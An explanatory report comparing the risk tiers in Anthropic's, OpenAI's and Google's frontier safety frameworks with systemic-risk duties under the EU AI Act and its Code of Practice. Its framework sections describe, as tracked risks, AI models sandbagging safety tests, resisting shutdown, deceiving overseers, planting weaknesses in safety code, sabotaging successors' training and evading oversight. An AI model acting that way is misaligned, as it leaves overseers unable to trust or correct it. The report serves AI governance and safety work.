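# How the risk tiers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google relate to systemic-risk obligations under the EU AI Act

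## Two sets of rules for the most capable AI models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, each publish a policy on what they will do if their models become able to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The policies and the law overlap and use similar terms, such as risks, thresholds and safeguards, but a model that triggers requirements under one does not necessarily trigger them under the other.

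### What a developer framework is

A developer framework is a company's promise to put certain safeguards in place if a model can do some dangerous thing. For example, if tests show that a model can guide someone with ordinary scientific training through making a known pathogen, the company commits to stop users from getting that help. It also commits to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, calls this an "if-then" structure and recommends it for dangers that do not exist yet. With this structure, a company does not have to heavily protect a weak model, and it knows in advance when that protection will be required.

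The promise usually involves two judgements. Developers begin with threat modelling, in which specialists work out how an attacker could use an AI model to cause a catastrophe and which capabilities the model would need. Those capabilities become the threshold against which the company tests its models. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. The Forum acknowledges that the baseline for this second judgement is unsettled. Some developers would measure the remaining risk against a fixed historical standard, while others would count only the risk their own model adds to what already exists. A fixed standard can cause a careful company to fall behind less careful rivals, but counting only added risk lets the tolerated risk rise as everyone's models improve.

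The frameworks deliberately cover few risks. The Forum reserves them for severe, large-scale harm that could arrive suddenly or be impossible to undo. There must be a credible path from the model to the harm, and the model must make matters worse than they would be with existing tools such as search engines.

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI followed later that year with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google's counterpart is the Frontier Safety Framework. Governments encouraged the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies. Four more companies joined later. By December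 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. Every policy also contains a procedure for updating it, so companies can change their own commitments. This is one reason people outside the companies wanted a law as well.

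### The layers of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the Act's four levels of risk as a pyramid: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. These levels apply to AI *systems*, meaning applications such as a program that sorts job candidates' CVs. They don't affect the obligations discussed here, which apply to AI *models*, the trained components on which companies build such applications. A separate chapter of the Act sets out two layers of obligations for models.

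The lower layer covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is whoever places the model on the EU market, so an American company that sells access to its model in Europe counts as one. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must:

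- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, for the authorities to request;
- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 53 does not require providers to make a dangerous model safer. That requirement comes from the additional rules for models with systemic risk in Articles 51, 52 and 55.

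Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be capable of spreading at scale along the value chain, that is, through the many products that depend on the model. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The phrase "any given time" means that the category changes as the most advanced models do.

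A model can enter the category in two ways, according to the text of *Article 51* reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The first is by having high-impact capabilities. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, which the Commission can make on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the high-impact condition, or once they know that it will, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 52*. They may argue in the notification that the model does not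 belong in the category.

Four duties follow from membership. In the wording of *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, they apply on top of everything in Article 53, and in substance they require a provider to:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it;
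2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, together with possible corrective measures;
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

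Article 55 does not divide these obligations into risk tiers. It does not distinguish a model that could help a novice with a known pathogen from one that could help an expert design a new one, and it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise criticised the duty to "assess and mitigate" because the Act leaves unclear what a company must actually do. Providers have to turn to the Code of Practice for that detail.

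### The standing of the Code

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with contributions from more than a thousand companies, academics, civil-society groups and others. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns Article 55 and therefore very few companies. Its chairs expected it to apply to between five and fifteen providers, according to a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This chapter also brings something like the companies' own frameworks into EU practice, because signatories commit to writing a safety framework, defining risk tiers in it and notifying the AI Office of the result.

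No company has to sign the Code. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) points out that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own and serves as guidance on existing ones. Signing makes it easier to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for this purpose, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

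Adherence to the Code is good evidence that a company complies with Article 55, but it is not conclusive. The Commission could in principle accept that a company had followed the Code and still find a breach of the Act. Article 55(2) attaches a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators take a company to be following the Act, to harmonised standards, the formal European standards that standardisation bodies develop at the Commission's request. Providers may "rely on" a code only until such a standard appears. In July 2026 the EU legislature confirmed this position in Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. A recital explains a law and does not bind anyone by itself, but this one agrees with the operative text. Early accounts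 got this wrong, including CSET's, which said in July 2025 that the Code offered the presumption.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the whole Code. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. The number was higher at the start, when Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. Companies can still sign at any time.

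xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded, chose a middle course. It announced on 31 July 2025, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, that it would sign the safety chapter alone, and it must therefore satisfy the Commission on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused the Code outright. According to Outlook Business, it argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the scope of the Act. Meta was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026. Its refusal releases it from the Code's commitments and from nothing else, since Articles 53 and 55 bind providers whether they sign or not.

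### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them only one year later for new models (from 2 August 2026) and two years later for models already on the market (from 2 August 2027), according to the Commission announcement reprinted in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself and impose fines.

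Shortly before the August 2026 date, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The omnibus gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, some of which now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which cover general-purpose models, or their starting date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) also concludes that the omnibus neither suspends nor defers the obligations for these models.

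The European Union has also made some minor changes to the AI Act that affect model providers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. Under the new Article 56(6), it instead assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. Model providers may now process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same supervisor will therefore usually oversee both a chatbot and its underlying model, although the new investigative powers in Articles 75a to 75d cover only the chatbot.

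Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are subject to both their own safety frameworks and the EU AI Act. If one of them tests a new model and concludes that it has crossed a threshold in the company's framework, the framework requires stronger safeguards. The company may also take on new duties under EU law at that point, or it may already have had the same legal duties for months before the test. A different model might cross none of the company's thresholds and still fall under Article 55. Whether reaching a company's tier also triggers a legal duty depends on how the company defines its tiers and on what triggers duties under the law.

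## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set their tiers today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all base their tiers on descriptions of dangerous things a model could do. They differ in how many tiers they set, what each tier describes and how often they revise their policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while OpenAI was still using its April 2025 text when it released a new model in September 2026. Google's text dates from April 2026.

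### Anthropic's ladder of safety levels

Language models were little more than chat programs when Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the company's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). That first policy arranged the if-then promises in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a more capable model required the stricter safeguards of the next step. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it could not yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

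In that first version, "ASL" could refer either to a set of safeguards or to the models that needed them. Since version 2.0, of October 2024, labels such as ASL-3 have, strictly speaking, referred only to the safeguards. Version 2.0 also introduced separate capability thresholds, which determined when Anthropic had to apply the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 and the last to use this design, defines the ASL Standards as technical and operational measures.

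Anthropic loosened its system of levels twice before abandoning it, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 2.0 turned a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer raise the safeguards automatically. Version 2.1, of March 2025, dropped a promise to design the tests for each level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in AI research, which makes it hard to place on a single scale.

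Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and one for the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They mainly address people with modest resources and expertise who want a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to the policy, lists four layers of protection that it had planned in October 2024:

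- access controls, which let the company relax some safeguards for users it has vetted;
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and can block them;
- slower monitoring, which examines suspicious conversations in more depth;
- a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's restrictions.

Alongside these layers, ASL-3 includes security measures, such as requiring an employee to get a colleague's approval before accessing the model's weights.

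Anthropic can give a model an ASL-3 label without establishing that the model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that some of its models clearly approached a threshold but that it was unsure whether they had passed it, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

### Why Anthropic gave up the ladder

Anthropic replaced its ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. By the company's account, the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost and had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, but there were problems with the levels above it.

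Part of the problem was that Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but instead found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. This ambiguity also weakened the policy's influence on others. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but it is harder to persuade them when it is unclear whether a model has crossed one.

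Anthropic also could not reach the higher levels alone. It cites, for example, the research institute RAND, whose highest security standard for model weights is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to meet it. Anthropic had assumed that governments would see the danger and help by the time it needed to reach those levels. It now judges that governments have moved slowly and that the political climate favours competitiveness and growth over safety rules. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

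Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

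Ambiguous tests are a good reason to stop attaching fixed lists of safeguards to numbered levels. They are a weaker reason to turn the strongest standards into recommendations, because a company can respond to doubt by taking precautions, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. The case for that second change depends on the argument about competition, which is a forecast. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

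Anthropic now uses the term "ASL" more narrowly, to describe the safeguards on its existing models. It has found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

### The four thresholds in version 3.4

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, centres on a table with three columns. The first describes a capability, or a way of using a model, that calls for stronger safeguards. The second summarises Anthropic's own plan, and the third gives its recommendation for all frontier developers. For the least demanding threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects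 to satisfy this recommendation but says it cannot commit unilaterally to the third column as a whole.

The first two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the "non-novel" threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

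The "novel" threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Only a few hundred leading specialists have the expertise to develop one, and their scarcity is the main obstacle for an attacker. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the place of such a specialist. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best universities, and asks whether the model would let this team do everything from designing the agent to releasing it. It compares this with what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, in version 3.3, to fit the threat more closely.

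The third threshold, "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", depends on a model's position as well as its abilities, so a model that meets it inside an AI company might not meet it in a customer's chat window. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. Such systems must also plausibly be able to carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic has in mind AI companies themselves, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

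The fourth threshold, automated R&D, covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could disrupt international security. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples, but currently assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold crossed if either of two tests is met.

The first test is whether the models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

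The second test is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities as a whole improve at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automated research, and not just more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

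Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a calculation. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Effective computation then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed if that growth happens in one year. This condition is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

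Anthropic has taken several attempts to define this test. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress between 2018 and 2024 into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Version 3.1 settled on faster progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue. AI systems could therefore do a large share of the company's research without meeting the second test, although they might still meet the first. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also determines which models Anthropic calls "highly capable", a term the company uses to decide when outsiders must review some of its Risk Reports.

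### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI has kept a more conventional set of levels. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has two, High and Critical. The earlier version also had "low" and "medium", which OpenAI removed because they played no practical part in its decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

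The levels apply in three fields, or Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. Four closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's conditions for including a risk, and the fifth is that OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. OpenAI is more specific than the Forum on two points. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it uses the tools of about 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a harm is new.

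OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A High model requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model also requires them during development.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself engineer or synthesise a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish once it has the right equipment |
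| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
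| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the speed of 2024 for several months |

In biology, OpenAI's High tier covers models that could help a novice make a known weapon, while Critical covers models that could help an expert make a new one. Anthropic draws a similar line between its two weapons thresholds. OpenAI also rates a model Critical if it can complete the work without any human, which Anthropic's definition doesn't include. The category also covers chemistry, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both because a biological attack could do more damage.

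The speed test for self-improvement compares new progress with OpenAI's own past progress. OpenAI gives the advance from o1 to o3 as an example of one generation. A model is Critical if it brings about an equivalent advance in a fifth of the time, or about four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has already happened by the time anyone can measure it, and the superhuman research agent the leading indicator.

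OpenAI also has five Research Categories, which lack High and Critical levels. They are not a milder grade of danger. Some cover threats that OpenAI does not yet understand well enough to measure, and others cover abilities that do no direct harm but could undermine its safeguards:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
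- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

The last of these used to be a Tracked Category. OpenAI moved it because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk on its own. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risk did not fit its criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The company has a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers.

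### Whether OpenAI has replaced version 2

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had prepared for High capability in biology in June 2025. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and on 7 August 2026 it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in that field.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment, and to take better account of what future models could do and where they would operate. OpenAI gave no date or new thresholds.

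Version 2 of OpenAI's framework appears to remain in force. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical under version 2's two cybersecurity conditions, which it repeated almost word for word. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at this level, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

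OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage of development: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. These stages are distinct from the High and Critical capability levels, so the rules for each stage can operate alongside those levels.

### Critical and tracked levels at Google

Google first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, said the September revision sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and added a lower kind of threshold.

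Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains five CCLs, each describing the minimum capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Three of them concern misuse:

- CBRN uplift level 1: the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm from CBRN weapons at a severe scale;
- cyber uplift level 1: the model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to have the same effect;
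- harmful manipulation level 1: the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable consequence.

Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially because research is at an early stage. For all three levels, Google compares the model with a world without generative AI. Because the levels refer to "expected harm", a model can reach a CCL by making a severe attack more likely, even if it makes no attack worse. Google does not specify how many deaths or how large a financial loss would count as severe harm, or how much additional expected harm is enough to reach a CCL.

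The other two CCLs concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D). A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and overall progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. All five CCLs have the number 1 in their names, but version 3.1 defines no level 2 in any of these areas.

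The new thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google has defined two so far. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale. It reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL if it has enough of both abilities that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control if the company takes no further precautions. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about one's own circumstances, such as where the model is running.

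Misalignment was previously a separate, exploratory area of the framework. In version 3.1, Google merged it with ML R&D and arranged the two as successive steps. The risk of misalignment may begin at the stealth TCL and could become severe at the ML R&D levels, as could the risks of misuse and wider disruption. Google therefore has no CCL for misalignment alone. It reasons that a model that does much of a company's AI research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general, whether the immediate cause is a misaligned model or a malicious person.

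Alert thresholds and TCLs both come before a CCL, but they serve different purposes. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a CCL because a model could reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response, which may include moving the threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the CCL still distant. A TCL marks a level of harm that requires attention in its own right. A model that could help someone carry out a limited chemical attack might reach the CBRN TCL, and Google would have to assess and reduce that risk even if no later version ever approached the CCL. Google has alert thresholds but no TCLs for cybersecurity and manipulation.

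### Comparing the three systems

The table below sets Anthropic's version 3.4 beside OpenAI's version 2 and Google's version 3.1.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four thresholds, each with a company plan and an industry recommendation | Two levels, High and Critical, in three categories | Five CCLs and two lower TCLs |
| Scale of harm | Catastrophic, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe for CCLs and significant for TCLs, without figures |
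| Chemical and biological weapons | Non-novel and novel weapons | High and Critical | One CCL and one TCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Research Category | Included in the CBRN levels |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High and Critical | One CCL |
| Manipulation | No separate threshold | Outside the framework | One exploratory CCL |
| Automated AI research | One threshold with two alternative tests | High and Critical | Two CCLs, acceleration and automation |
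| Misalignment | One threshold, for high-stakes settings | Several Research Categories | One TCL, for stealth and situational awareness |

The labels "ASL-3", "High" and "CCL" refer to different kinds of things, so they are not equivalent levels. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that Anthropic can apply to a model even if it is not sure the model is dangerous. High is OpenAI's rating of what a model can do in one field. A CCL also describes a capability, but Google writes a separate one for each threat and has no common scale for ranking them.

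The companies also use the same word for different thresholds. Google's "Critical" Capability Level for CBRN concerns people with low to medium resources, which makes it closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. To reach OpenAI's Critical, a model must either help an expert create a new weapon or make a weapon without human help. In biology, the closest equivalents are Anthropic's non-novel threshold, OpenAI's High and Google's CBRN uplift level 1, but their baselines differ. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021 and Google with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic names no comparison year for its non-novel threshold.

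The differences are wider for automated research. OpenAI's High tier requires only the equivalent of a good engineering assistant for each researcher, which would fall well short of Anthropic's threshold. Above that level, Anthropic looks for progress at twice the normal rate and OpenAI at five times the 2024 rate, while Google requires a "substantial" acceleration but gives no number. Anthropic would count a model that replaces its research staff at up to five times their cost, whereas Google expects roughly equal cost but considers only one team at a time. The same model, with the same test results, could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's.

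## What the EU Code of Practice means by a systemic risk tier

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model either has systemic risk or does not, and the same duties apply to every model that does. The Act has no capability levels of its own, so it offers no basis for choosing between the companies' thresholds. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that defining the systemic-risk class too broadly could burden smaller companies unnecessarily, and that defining it too narrowly could leave serious dangers unaddressed.

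*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) adds systemic risk tiers within the class, each corresponding to a certain level of systemic risk from a model. The Code does not list the tiers. Each company defines its own in a Safety and Security Framework, the document in which it explains to the AI Office how it manages systemic risk, and uses them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Reaching a tier changes which safeguards the company needs, but not the model's legal class.

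### The conditions in Measure 4.1

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define "appropriate" tiers for every systemic risk it identifies for its model. These always include the four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). The tiers for each risk must meet three conditions.

A company must define each tier by what a model can do. The definition may also include the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), risk estimates or other metrics, but it cannot rely on these alone. For example, "likely to cause a billion euros of damage" would not be enough by itself, but "can break into a well-defended network without human help" could be.

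A tier must also be measurable. The Code does not define "measurable" or require a number, and a company may estimate the size of a risk with a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical". But companies compare models with tiers, so the most natural reading is that a company must be able to name evidence that would show a model has reached a tier and evidence that would show it has not.

Finally, for each risk, the company must define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise it would have no description of the next level of danger and no safeguards planned for it. If the model reaches the highest tier, the company must define a new one. Anthropic's first policy, which left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, would have broken this rule as soon as a model reached ASL-3.

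A company may use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four the Code specifies. For example, a company that treats privacy as a systemic risk might set a maximum rate at which its model reveals personal data in tests. It could not replace tiers with such a limit for manipulation, which is one of the four, even though Google still describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory.

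The framework must also explain how the company will use its tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and why this method works. The explanation must cover the overall risk as well as each risk separately, since a model could fall just short of the highest tier in all four areas and still be too dangerous as a whole. The Code does not prescribe a way to combine risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, lists some options. One is to limit the probability of a particular outcome, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another is to multiply the likelihood of each harm by its impact.

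The Code also does not set a level of acceptable risk. The company chooses the tiers, justifies them and decides whether its model passes. The main limit on its freedom is the requirement that the framework be "state-of-the-art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves. A company with much laxer tiers than its competitors would struggle to justify them to the AI Office. The requirement is a weaker check on a mistake that all the companies share, although the definition also refers to the forefront of research.

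Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which might let a company loosen its criteria when it wants to advance its models because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe ones. The signatories discussed these clauses in July 2026 at a meeting of their Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

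### What a framework must say about its tiers

Measure 1.1 lists what a company has to write down. For its tiers, the framework must contain:

- a description and justification of the tiers and of how the company uses them;
- a high-level description of the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far;
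- an account of whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model, and how.

The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

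The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's August 2025 draft leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If a company entered three months for the 10th percentile of its cyber forecast, it would be estimating a one in ten chance that it will have a model beyond its current highest cyber tier within three months.

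These forecasts matter because some safeguards take a long time to build. Suppose a company expects to reach its next cyber tier in eight months but needs a year to install the security measures the tier requires. With the forecast, the company would see the gap in time to slow down or start the work sooner.

The Code lets companies use estimates they have produced with other providers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at an earlier Taskforce meeting considered combining their forecasts into a view of the whole industry. Combining forecasts could correct for one company's optimism, but the result is meaningful only if the companies are predicting the same event. Each company writes its own tiers, so one company's "tier 2" may be far more dangerous than another's. The companies would first have to agree on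 a common capability to forecast.

### How a company checks a model against its tiers

Measure 1.2 combines an occasional full assessment with lighter checks in between. The full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model, information from other sources and scenarios of how harm could occur.
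3. It compares the results with its tiers or other criteria and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

A company must complete this process before it places a model on the market. It must repeat the process whenever it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or giving the model powerful new tools. For its most capable models, it must usually repeat it at least every six months. It does not have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

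The company runs the lighter checks throughout the model's life, including during training. They can be automated tests and do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. The company decides in advance what will trigger them, such as a date, an amount of training computation or an expansion of access to more users. Under METR's template, for example, the company tests the model each time its effective computation doubles, after each phase of further training, and before new teams get access to it.

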